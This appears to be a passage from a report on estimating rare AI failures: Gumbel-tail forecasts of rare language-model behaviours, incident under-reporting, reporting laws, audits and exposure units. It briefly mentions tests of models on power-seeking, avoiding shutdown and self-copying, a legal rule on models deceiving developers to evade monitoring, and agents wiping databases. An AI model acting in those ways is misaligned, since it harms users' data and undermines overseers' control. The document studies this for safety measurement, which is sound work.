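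Suppose sensors record 200 cars that stray at least half a metre off a road, and 50 of them stray at least one metre. The number falls by a factor of four when the distance doubles. A row of trees stands eight metres from the road, which is four doublings from half a metre. If the number keeps falling at the same rate, the estimated probability that a car straying at least half a metre will reach the trees is (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4%, even if none of the 200 cars got that far.

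This calculation magnifies small errors. By chance, the number of cars beyond one metre could easily have been 38 or 62 instead of 50, which would have made the estimate 0.13% or 0.92%, a sevenfold range. Fitting the curve to all 200 distances would reduce the range to about fivefold, if the Pareto distribution is correct.

The method also assumes that mild and extreme events come from the same process. If the drivers who reach the trees are mostly asleep, a curve fitted mainly to drivers who notice and steer back would underestimate the number of crashes.

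Even with a suitable distribution, extrapolation may be no better than counting. Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* that estimating a probability *p* to within 10% by counting takes roughly 480/*p* observations. They found that on heavy-tailed data, where very large values are relatively common, a widely used extreme value method needed more observations than counting to reach the same accuracy for probabilities of about one in a million or higher. Researchers who know the exact family of distributions need far fewer observations. Extrapolation is therefore most useful when there is good evidence for the shape of the tail, or when a rough answer is enough.

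### Forecasting rare language model behaviours

The same query to a language model can produce different answers, so the probability of a particular behaviour is another continuous measure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows that behaviour. A query that produces a safe answer in a test might still produce a dangerous one once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, used these probabilities to forecast a model's behaviour over many more queries than they had tested.

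Their *Gumbel-tail* method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each query in an evaluation set.
2. Convert it to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*, where *S*(*ψ*) is the share of queries that score above *ψ*.
4. For a deployment with *n* queries, find the score that a share of 1/*n* should exceed, *ψ*ₙ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert it back to a probability.

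The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values approximately follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of *S* is close to a straight line in the tail. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to this type. They support this assumption by analogy with how language models improve with more training, and by checking the forecasts.

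In practice, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by a constant percentage each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 elicits the failure with probability 10⁻⁸, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000. An ordinary test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no failures. But the forecast is sensitive to how fast the exponent shrinks. If it shrank by only 30% at each further step, the worst query in 100,000 would have a probability of about 1% instead of 10%.

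### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues used a language model to generate 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They divided these into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and separate simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, and tested two Claude models from 2024 and the corresponding base models. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is lower than the probability of a harmful answer of any kind.

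The forecasts cover three quantities. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability of any query in the deployment. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. The *aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour if the model answers every query once. Aggregate risk can be high even when every query has a very low elicitation probability. For example, 100,000 queries with a probability of 10⁻⁵ each give a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer.

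For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal model, which uses all the evaluation queries instead of just the ten highest scores. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

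An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. So the method is usually fairly accurate but sometimes very wrong, and a developer who makes a single forecast can't easily tell which kind they have. Larger evaluation sets reduced the average error from 2.0 with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

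The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal model. An unbiased method would do so about half the time. The Gumbel-tail method therefore tends to overestimate, which is the safer error for a developer deciding whether to release a model, but its forecasts need correction before they can serve as accurate estimates of a failure rate.

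In a smaller but more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error for worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. However, they tested only 10,000 queries per setting, so the forecasts didn't extrapolate as far. Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute, and measuring very small probabilities would require far more samples.

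They then tested forecasts of behaviour that no user had deliberately provoked. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job) and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts for the worst prompt had an average error of 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal model. When no prompt in the evaluation set had made the model favour the bad option, which is when forecasting matters most, the errors were 0.19 and 0.28 respectively. A model that picks a bad option in a multiple-choice question may act differently when it has real tools.

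Forecasts can also help compare models. One test used them to predict which of two models would find a more effective harmful query with the same amount of computing. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. They were right 79% of the time when the true results differed by more than a factor of 100. The method can therefore detect large differences between systems, but it is much less reliable for small ones.

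### From rare queries to severe outcomes

All of these forecasts assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same source. Replaying real production conversations can bring an evaluation closer to actual use, but users change their habits and attackers adapt to the model. The forecasts were also tested only on increases of up to 1,000-fold in the number of queries. Popular models receive billions of queries a day, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a million-fold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to that scale, but they lacked the resources to test this.

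The method extrapolates to rarer queries, but not to worse behaviour. A developer who measures how often queries lead an agent to delete a temporary file can forecast what share of a million queries will reliably cause this. The same measurements can't be used to forecast how often the agent will wipe a customer database, because that is a different behaviour with its own elicitation probabilities. The developer would have to measure those separately, and could do so even if every sampled run had been safe, as long as the model's output probabilities were available.

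A developer could instead try to extrapolate along a scale of harm, as traffic researchers do with distance. For example, it could record the number of files lost in each incident and fit a curve to the largest losses. This might work if large losses happened in the same way as small ones. But an agent that usually deletes files one at a time might destroy a whole database with a single command, and a curve fitted to its file deletions could not be used to estimate how often it issues that command.

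A developer could combine forecasting with precursor analysis by using elicitation probabilities to forecast how many destructive commands an agent will issue, then multiplying that number by the measured chances that the permission check and the backup fail. The errors in the forecast and in the safeguard estimates would also multiply. If the forecast of 200 commands were too low by a factor of 20, about the average error for aggregate risk, and dependence between the safeguards made them fail together five times as often as estimated, the company would lose data permanently 100 times instead of once.

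## Which failures get reported

A company with complete logs can count its agent's destructive commands. Regulators, researchers and customers usually have to rely on failures that somebody noticed and chose to report. Their estimates depend on the third premise of the argument for using low-harm events, which is that analysts can avoid uneven reporting or correct for it.

### Severity

People are usually more likely to report failures that do more harm. If an agent wipes a customer's database, the customer will complain within hours. If it puts a wrong date in a summary, the user may never notice, or may just correct it.

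Suppose a system has 10,000 minor failures and 10 serious ones in a year, and people report 1% of the minor failures and 90% of the serious ones.

| | Failures that occur | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Serious | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Minor failures per serious one | 1,000 | | 11 |

Someone who saw only the reports would think one failure in 12 was serious, when the true share is about one in 1,000. The reported ratio of serious to minor failures is too high by a factor of 90, because 90% of serious failures are reported but only 1% of minor ones. Collecting more reports wouldn't change that. The error gets worse if a company applies the public ratio to its own complete logs. It would multiply 10,000 logged minor failures by 9/100 and predict 900 serious failures instead of 10.

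The apparent ratio also shifts when reporting changes. If people reported 2% of minor failures instead of 1%, failures would seem milder on average, even though the system had not changed.

Public records of AI agents contain few harmless failures. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) collects 487 records of events involving agents. In 92 of them, an agent failed without an attacker provoking it, and 87 of those failures (95%) caused real harm. Near misses are almost certainly more common than they are in these records, but few people publish an account of a command that a permission check blocked.

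The share of reported events that involve real harm also depends heavily on who publishes the reports. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved real harm. One website was the first source for 75 of the 336, none of which involved real harm. Leaving out that website raised the share to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raised it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat the 24% as a description of their collection, not as an estimate of the risk of using an agent.

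### Other influences on reporting

Databases built from news stories contain more of the kinds of failures that journalists write about. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three public databases and counted 9,001 incidents since 2016. They warn that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. If a Google chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in English, newspapers may well cover it. Journalists are much less likely to hear about the same advice given in Amharic by a small company's chatbot. Large companies also have more users, so they would have more incidents even if their systems were no worse.

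Companies rarely report AI incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and found that the companies had reported only 33 (1.7%) in those filings. This figure understates what companies would tell a safety regulator, because the filings only have to cover risks that matter to investors, and a single incident at Apple or Amazon may be too small to matter to them. A company's size can therefore make an incident more likely to reach the newspapers but less likely to appear in the company's filings.

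Better detection raises counts too. If a developer replaces a monitor that catches 10% of failures of a certain kind with one that catches 40%, its recorded failures of that kind will quadruple even if the actual number stays the same. Ranking companies by recorded failures could therefore put the most careful one last.

Legal risk gives companies a reason not to record failures. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points out that a written account of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, says that many companies collect user complaints and bug reports without labelling them as incidents. Some of the missing data may therefore exist inside companies, where outsiders can't use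 it.

### A comparison with California's collision reports

For one kind of AI, researchers can compare a news-based count with a mandatory one. California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on its public roads to report any collision within ten days, and penalises those that don't. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database over 85 months. (They date the period from January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months, so one of the figures must be wrong.)

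The database had 0–4 incidents a month and the state had 0–22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.123. Late news coverage doesn't explain the weak correlation, because shifting one series by up to six months never raised it above 0.199.

Abraham and colleagues also used each series separately to assign every month to one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". The two series gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was

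κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Much of this disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so those months were in the phase "no evidenced occurrence". Abraham and colleagues say that California had at least one collision every month (although this conflicts with their range of 0–22), so no month in the state's series could be in that phase. In the other 39 months, the two series agreed 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance.

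Small counts also limit the correlation. Suppose California averaged 10 collisions a month with a standard deviation of 5, and each collision had the same independent 7% chance of entering the database. The database would be a fair sample of the collisions, with about 0.7 incidents a month, but the expected correlation would be only 0.4. The observed correlation of 0.123 has a 95% interval of about −0.09 to 0.33, which is below 0.4. In this example, chance variation accounts for much of the gap between 0.123 and 1, but probably not all of it.

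In a third test, an algorithm searched each series for lasting shifts. It found five in the state's data and three in the database's, and only two matched. The three shifts missing from the database came in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023. Abraham and colleagues link them to changes in testing during the pandemic and to the suspension of Cruise, a self-driving company.

The comparison is good evidence that monthly counts from news stories can't replace mandatory reports of self-driving collisions. It is weaker evidence about how many collisions the news missed, because the two sources cover different events. The news database includes cases outside California and cases involving Tesla's driver assistance, while California's reports include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover.

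Comparing news-based counts of self-driving crashes with mandatory reports also can't show how well such counts work for other kinds of AI. Self-driving crashes happen in public and get a lot of press attention, so news coverage of failures in office software is probably even less complete. But nobody can run the same test on chatbots or hiring software without a mandatory record to compare with. Chance variation would at least be a smaller problem in a database with hundreds of similar incidents a month.

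Reading the individual entries was more useful than counting them. Using only the database, Abraham and colleagues identified Cruise's expansion in California in 2022 and its withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. But they already knew the industry's history, so it is unclear whether experts could do the same for a less familiar technology.

### What the law requires

Mandatory reporting of other AI failures is still limited. The table covers four legal duties in the European Union, California and New York.

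| Law | Who must report | Position in December 2026 | Near misses | Exposure data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Applies | Not required | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Applies formally, but probably has little effect before December 2027 | Not required | Not required |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Applies | Only one narrow kind | Not required |
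| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Probably as in California | Not required |

Both EU duties concern serious incidents. The definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, requires that an incident "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed harms, including death, serious damage to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An event that could have killed someone but didn't is outside the definition unless it caused one of the other harms.

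Article 73 started to apply on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, few if any providers are likely to have to report. Most systems already on the market by those dates will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, so the first reports will mainly concern newer systems.

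Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 amendments, confirms that the amendments did not postpone the article's obligations. The reports have evidently not given the European Commission all the information it wants. It recently asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

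California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Most of the definition covers catastrophic harm, or death and injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring and this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, which the developer must report even if nobody is hurt. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but allows only 72 hours. If a coding agent wiped a small firm's database, the agent's developer would probably not have to report it in either state.

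None of the four provisions requires developers to report how many tasks, conversations or users a system had. Even if developers reported every serious incident, a regulator would need this exposure data from another source to calculate a rate. Outsiders may not get the incident counts either because, as Allmendinger and colleagues note, providers report to authorities under Article 73, not to the public.

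The EU's forms may at least help to measure delays in detecting and reporting incidents. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), a draft form for Article 73, has separate fields for the dates of the incident, its detection and the report. With those dates, a regulator could estimate how many reports of last month's incidents are still to come.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

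In aviation, data on near misses come mainly from voluntary reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics describe what went wrong, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days.

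This encourages people to describe mistakes that nobody else would have discovered. A pilot can explain that two switches feel identical in the dark, which an automatic flight record would not show, and the manufacturer can change the switches after a single report. In a similar system for AI, an engineer might report that an agent nearly deleted live data because the test and live servers had almost the same name, and other companies could then check their own server names.

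The number of such reports is a poor guide to how often the events happen. Pilots have more reason to report a mistake that could get them punished, such as flying at the wrong altitude in view of air traffic control, than one that nobody saw. A safety bulletin about confusing runway signs may prompt many reports about signs that have been there for years. Kumar and colleagues cite NASA's statement that its reports can't be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend. Forty genuine reports of separate events show only that the event happened at least 40 times.

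Reporting can be nearly complete for some events. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. A bird strike often leaves visible evidence, and nobody is blamed for it. If 910 reports arrived in a year, an analyst could divide by 0.91 and estimate 1,000 collisions. That correction requires a separate study of how often events get reported, and AI incident databases have no such study.

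Wei and Heim also found that few reporting systems both help people learn and hold them accountable, because the threat of a fine discourages voluntary reports. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists both early detection of risks and accountability as aims of Article 73. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems for learning and accountability. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, and it can also punish violations.

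### When a falling count is bad news

A company can reduce its incident count by making people reluctant to report. Suppose an AI system has 1,000 failures in a year and employees report 10% of them, or 100. Management then ties bonuses to a low count. The next year failures rise 20% to 1,200, but employees report only 5% of them, so the count falls 40% to 60.

Penalties for a failure can also discourage companies from reporting it. California's rule for self-driving cars instead penalizes companies for not reporting a collision, which gives them a reason to report even a trivial one. Such a rule works best when someone else is likely to find out about the failure. Collisions usually have witnesses, so the rule suits them better than it would suit wrong answers in private conversations, which may go unseen by anyone else.

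If reports of minor failures halve while reports of serious ones stay at nine a year, employees may have stopped reporting the failures that are easy to hide. But the developer could also have fixed a common, harmless fault, and nine serious failures a year are too few to show a modest change. Management would have to look for unreported failures to find out which had happened.

Apparent safety improvements have the same ambiguity. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which recorded injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. The mines may have become safer, or managers may have recorded fewer of the injuries that occurred.

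### Auditing a random sample

The most direct way to correct for under-reporting is to check a random sample of tasks, whether or not anyone complained about them. Suppose a system performs a million tasks, users report 100 failures, and reviewers find 20 failures in a random sample of 2,000 tasks. The estimated failure rate is 1%, or 10,000 failures in total, with a 95% interval of about 6,100 to 15,400. Users therefore reported about 1% of failures, with an interval of 0.6% to 1.6%.

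This assumes that the logs are complete and that reviewers, or the automated graders that often replace them, can recognise failures. The sample also has to be random. If reviewers checked only the tasks that users complained about, they would learn how often complaints are justified but nothing about failures that users missed.

Random audits usually miss rare failures. If 10 of the million tasks ended in a serious failure, a random sample of 2,000 would have about a 2% chance of including one. The company can improve the odds by checking more of the tasks in which serious failures are possible. If only 20,000 tasks involved live customer data, reviewers could check all of them, plus a small random sample of the rest. The company would then have to weight each group's failure rate by its share of all tasks, or it would greatly overestimate the overall rate.

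### Capture–recapture

Without a random sample, researchers can sometimes compare two incomplete lists of failures to estimate how many are missing from both. Biologists developed this method, called *capture–recapture*, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose users report 60 wrong deletions by a coding agent, an automatic monitor detects 50, and 15 are on both lists. The monitor found 15 of the users' 60 cases, or a quarter. If it finds a quarter of all wrong deletions, its 50 cases imply a total of 200. In general, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ cases on the two lists and *m* on both,

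estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 60 × 50 / 15 = 200

The two lists contain 95 different deletions, so about 105 are missing from both. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total from about 200 to about 193, with a 95% interval of roughly 130 to 260.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't change a failure's chance of being on the other. Differences in severity usually violate this assumption, because users and monitors both tend to notice the worst failures. Suppose there are really 1,000 wrong deletions, of which 100 are obvious and 900 are subtle. Each list independently catches 50% of the obvious ones and 2% of the subtle ones.

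| | True number | Expected on each list | Expected on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Subtle | 900 | 18 | 0.36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 68 | about 25 |

The formula gives 68 × 68 / 25.36, or about 182, less than a fifth of the true number. Estimating the two groups separately would remove this bias in principle, but usually no subtle deletion would appear on both lists, so the formula would divide by zero.

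Analysts also have to recognise when two records describe the same failure. If they missed 5 of the 15 matches in the first example, the estimate would rise from 200 to 300. Matching records would be a problem for anyone comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor. Mengesha and colleagues note that the two define incidents differently, and that the monitor groups news stories within a four-day window, so later coverage of the same event can create another entry. Both sources also depend on the news. A widely covered incident is likely to be in both and an unpublicised one in neither, so the formula would probably give a total that is far too low.

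Having more than two sources can help, partly because analysts can then model some of the dependence between them. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) sets up a model for incidents that several reporting systems may have recorded. It divides incidents into groups and records which systems reported each one and how many people died. Recording the size of each AI incident would also be useful.

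Adding more sources can't reveal failures that had no chance of appearing in any of them. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source for their registry and merged duplicates among 602 candidate events, leaving 487 records. They warn that the duplicates can't show how many events nobody disclosed, because the sources overlap and were not a random sample.

### Bounds on unreported failures

An analyst who can't estimate the probability that a failure gets reported may still be able to set its highest and lowest plausible values. Dividing the number of reports by each value gives a range for the number of failures.

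In the example with 100 reports of minor failures and 9 of serious ones, suppose the analyst knows only that people report 0.5–5% of minor failures and 70–100% of serious ones. The table shows how this uncertainty changes the estimates.

| | Reports | 95% interval for expected reports | Range for expected failures | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 100 | 81 to 122 | 1,600 to 24,300 | 15 |
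| Serious | 9 | 4.1 to 17.1 | 4.1 to 24.4 | 6 |

After accounting for uncertainty about what share of failures get reported, the analyst knows the number of minor failures less precisely than the number of serious ones, even though there are eleven times as many reports of minor failures. Even with a million reports of minor failures, the highest possible number of them would still be ten times the lowest. A small audit that reduced the uncertainty about reporting would help much more than additional reports.

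The limits have to come from evidence. In this example, an analyst who assumed that people report at least 5% of minor failures would exclude the true rate of 1%.

### Comparing periods

Comparing two years avoids some of these problems because the reporting probability cancels out if it is stable. Analysts can also allow for small changes in it. Suppose reports fall from 100 to 70 with the same amount of use. If the reporting probability changed by no more than 10% in either direction, the number of failures fell by 22% to 36%, before allowing for chance. The number of failures would be unchanged only if the reporting probability had also fallen by 30%.

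Delays are fairly easy to handle. An analyst can compare the 2025 incidents known by the end of January 2026 with the 2024 incidents known by the end of January 2025, so that both years' incidents have had the same time to be reported. Abraham and colleagues instead estimated the usual delays and adjusted recent counts upwards. If 60% of incidents normally enter a database within three months, and 30 have been entered after three months, the adjusted count is 50. Both methods assume that delays have stayed the same.

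The effect of publicity on the counts is harder to remove. Abraham and colleagues adjusted their deepfake counts for Google searches for "deepfake" and for the availability of deepfake software. The raw counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted series had already jumped in March 2022. However, as with the posts about scheming, the adjustment may remove part of a real increase.

Reporting is most likely to be stable within one company over a few months, with the same monitor, staff and rules, but it can change a great deal over several years. Allmendinger and colleagues found that in 2022, 68% of incidents involved a type of risk that the company had not mentioned in its financial filings before the incident and did not mention in the next one. By the first half of 2026, the share had fallen to 26%. These figures are about warnings to investors, not incident reports, but they show how quickly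 companies can change what they disclose. A company that wants to compare years could audit a small random sample each year to check whether the share of failures that users report has changed.

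## Choosing and estimating a measure of exposure

After correcting its failure count for under-reporting, a company still has to divide it by exposure to get a rate. The fourth premise of the argument for using low-harm events is that analysts can measure exposure in a unit that makes comparison fair. Analysts can choose from many units for AI systems, and the choice can determine which of two systems looks safer. Outsiders also have to estimate exposure, because companies publish little about how much people use their products or for what.

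### Units of exposure

Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A *turn* is one message from the user together with the model's reply. A *tool call* is an instruction from the model to another program, such as a command to search a database.

| Unit | Question that a rate in this unit answers | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | How many failures come with a given amount of text? | Wordier answers lower the rate |
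| Turns | How often is a single reply bad? | Splitting work into smaller steps lowers the rate |
| Conversations | How many conversations go wrong? | A two-minute chat counts as much as a six-hour one |
| Users per week | How many people does a failure affect each week? | Heavier use by the same people raises the rate |
| Tasks | How likely is a piece of work to go wrong? | Tasks differ in size and often have no clear end |
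| Tool calls | How often is an action harmful? | Needless calls lower the rate |
| Agent hours | How many failures should a supervisor expect per hour? | A faster agent does more in each hour |
| Decisions acted on | How often does a bad output affect what somebody does? | Few organisations record which outputs people used |

When people change how many messages they send, the failure rate per user can change even if the rate per message doesn't. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start. If one reply in a thousand is bad throughout, these users would get 50% more bad replies a day. A doctor might reasonably worry about that increase, but a developer who wants to know whether the model got worse needs the rate per message, which hasn't changed.

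Total hours of use may not show which conversations are riskiest. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of teenage users talk to ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break. If 2% did so every day, those sessions would make up about a quarter of all the time teenagers spend on it. For a failure that occurs mainly in very long conversations, the number of long sessions would be a much better measure of exposure than the average of 15 minutes a day.

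### Inferences, decisions and patients

Santoro considers three possible units of exposure for hospitals, where AI systems already influence diagnosis and treatment. The smallest is the *inference*, which is any output of the system, whether or not a clinician sees it. The next is the *AI-assisted decision*, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The largest is the *patient encounter* in which an AI system was active in any way.

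Suppose a hospital has 50,000 such encounters in a year. The software produces 200 outputs in each, or 10 million in total, and clinicians respond to 40,000 recommendations. Wrong recommendations harm 20 patients. The failure rate is then 2 per million inferences, 5 per 10,000 decisions or 4 per 10,000 encounters.

If the software recalculates its risk scores twice as often, the number of inferences doubles and the rate per inference halves, even though the same 20 patients are harmed. If the hospital adds AI note-taking to another 50,000 visits, the rate per encounter also halves. Neither change affects the rate per decision, so decisions are the best of the three measures for judging recommendations. Santoro points out that most electronic health records don't mark which decisions involved AI, though better logging could fix that. Encounters are the easiest to approximate from existing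 data.

The rate per decision also leaves out failures in which the system should have made a recommendation but didn't. If a sepsis alarm stays silent when it should have sounded, the clinician has nothing to respond to, so the failure isn't part of any AI-assisted decision. To include missed diagnoses, a hospital would have to count the patients the system was monitoring.

Even a well-measured rate of harm per decision would not show that AI caused the harm. Santoro notes that showing causation requires a comparison with care that did not involve AI. Santoro also wants hospitals to break down exposure by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because a low overall rate can hide a high rate in a small group.

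### Failures per turn and per task

Two coding agents, A and B, each start the same 1,000 tasks. A works in many small steps and B in a few large ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 800 | 900 |
| Turns | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 60 | 40 |
| Failures per 1,000 turns | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Failures per 100 completed tasks | 7.5 | 4.4 |

A fails half as often as B per turn but 1.7 times as often per completed task. The two rates are related by

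failures per completed task = failures per turn × turns per completed task

A needs 37.5 turns for each completed task and B needs about 11. The extra turns more than cancel A's advantage on each one.

A company with a fixed amount of work to hand over should choose B. The rate per turn would be more useful for planning human review, because the company can use it to estimate how many bad steps a reviewer will find in a day's reading. But it is a poor way to compare agents, because a developer can lower it just by making an agent work in smaller steps.

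The table includes failures in tasks that the agents never finished. Leaving out these failures would make an agent look more reliable if it gave up after deleting the wrong folder.

### Use in which the failure was possible

A given type of failure can't occur in most uses of a general-purpose system. A chatbot can't invent a legal citation while it converts a recipe to metric units, for example. The total number of messages is therefore a good measure of exposure only if the share of messages in which the failure could occur stays constant.

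That share can change quickly. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, describes OpenAI data in which practical advice has overtaken writing as the most common use. Suppose that over the same period the total number of requests doubled and failures in writing tasks rose by 50%. Failures per request would have fallen by 25%. But the number of writing requests would have grown only by a factor of

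2 × 0.21 / 0.34 ≈ 1.24

so failures per writing request would have risen by about 21%. An analyst who divided by total use would report an improvement in a system that had become worse at writing.

Counting only relevant use as exposure removes much of this problem, but the mix of cases within that use can still differ. Comparisons of self-driving and human drivers have to adjust for such differences. Narrowing the exposure also leaves fewer cases, and somebody has to identify them. Software can easily list the tasks in which an agent had permission to delete files, but finding every conversation in which a user was thinking about suicide is much harder, because people hint at it or discuss it in fiction.

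The system can influence how many opportunities it has to fail. An agent might ask for access to live databases in tasks that don't need it. Most of those extra tasks would end without harm, so its failure rate per task with access would fall even though it was taking more risks. The developer can avoid this by defining an opportunity in terms of what the customer asked for rather than what the agent did. A chatbot raises a similar problem if it becomes easier to confide in, because more users will tell it about suicidal thoughts.

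### The SORT framework

Analysts outside the company usually can't count opportunities directly. Mengesha and colleagues offer them a procedure that starts with their template for defining risk events. The template's four parts are subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe (SORT). The researchers adapted it from one that doctors use to frame clinical questions.

| Part | Meaning | In their study of chatbots and self-harm |
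|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between users in the United States and chatbots |
| Opportunity | What exposes the subject to harm | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | The period | One calendar year, either 2024 or 2025 |

The subject and the opportunity together define the exposure. The analyst then estimates exposure and harm separately for two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

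1. An authoritative source gives the number directly, as mandatory crash reports do.
2. The analyst combines partial sources. For example, census data on age and a survey about scams could give the number of people who receive calls with cloned voices.
3. Experts give a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The weaker of the two estimates limits confidence in the result, so good harm data can't make up for a poor estimate of exposure.

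Tier 4 is the most unusual because it gives analysts a recognised way to decline to answer. Mengesha and colleagues used it themselves for cyberattacks on large financial companies. They found counts of successful attacks but no estimate of how many had failed, so they had no measure of opportunities.

### Chatbots and self-harm, step by step

The estimate for the self-harm question combines partial sources because no direct count of the relevant conversations was found. It starts with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, divides by ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic to estimate the users of all chatbots, and multiplies by 18% to estimate how many are in the United States.

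| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users per week | 140 million | 850 million |
| ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic | 75% | about 63% (implied by the total) |
| US users of all chatbots per week | 34 million | 243 million |
| 0.15% of those users | 51,000 | 365,000 |

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues counted one such conversation a week for each of these users.

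If the number of users grew linearly between the known points, the average number of weekly US users was about 52 million in 2024 and 157 million in 2025. Multiplying by 0.15% and by 52 weeks gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

The last input is how often the chatbot responded badly. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published test results to estimate the share of undesired responses from whichever model was ChatGPT's default at the time. The estimated share was 60% from January 2024 to July 2025, then dropped when OpenAI released GPT-5 and again when it updated the model.

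| Period in 2025 | Undesired responses | Approximate share of the year's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| January to July | 60% | 44% |
| August and September | 20% | 20% |
| October to December | 8% | 36% |

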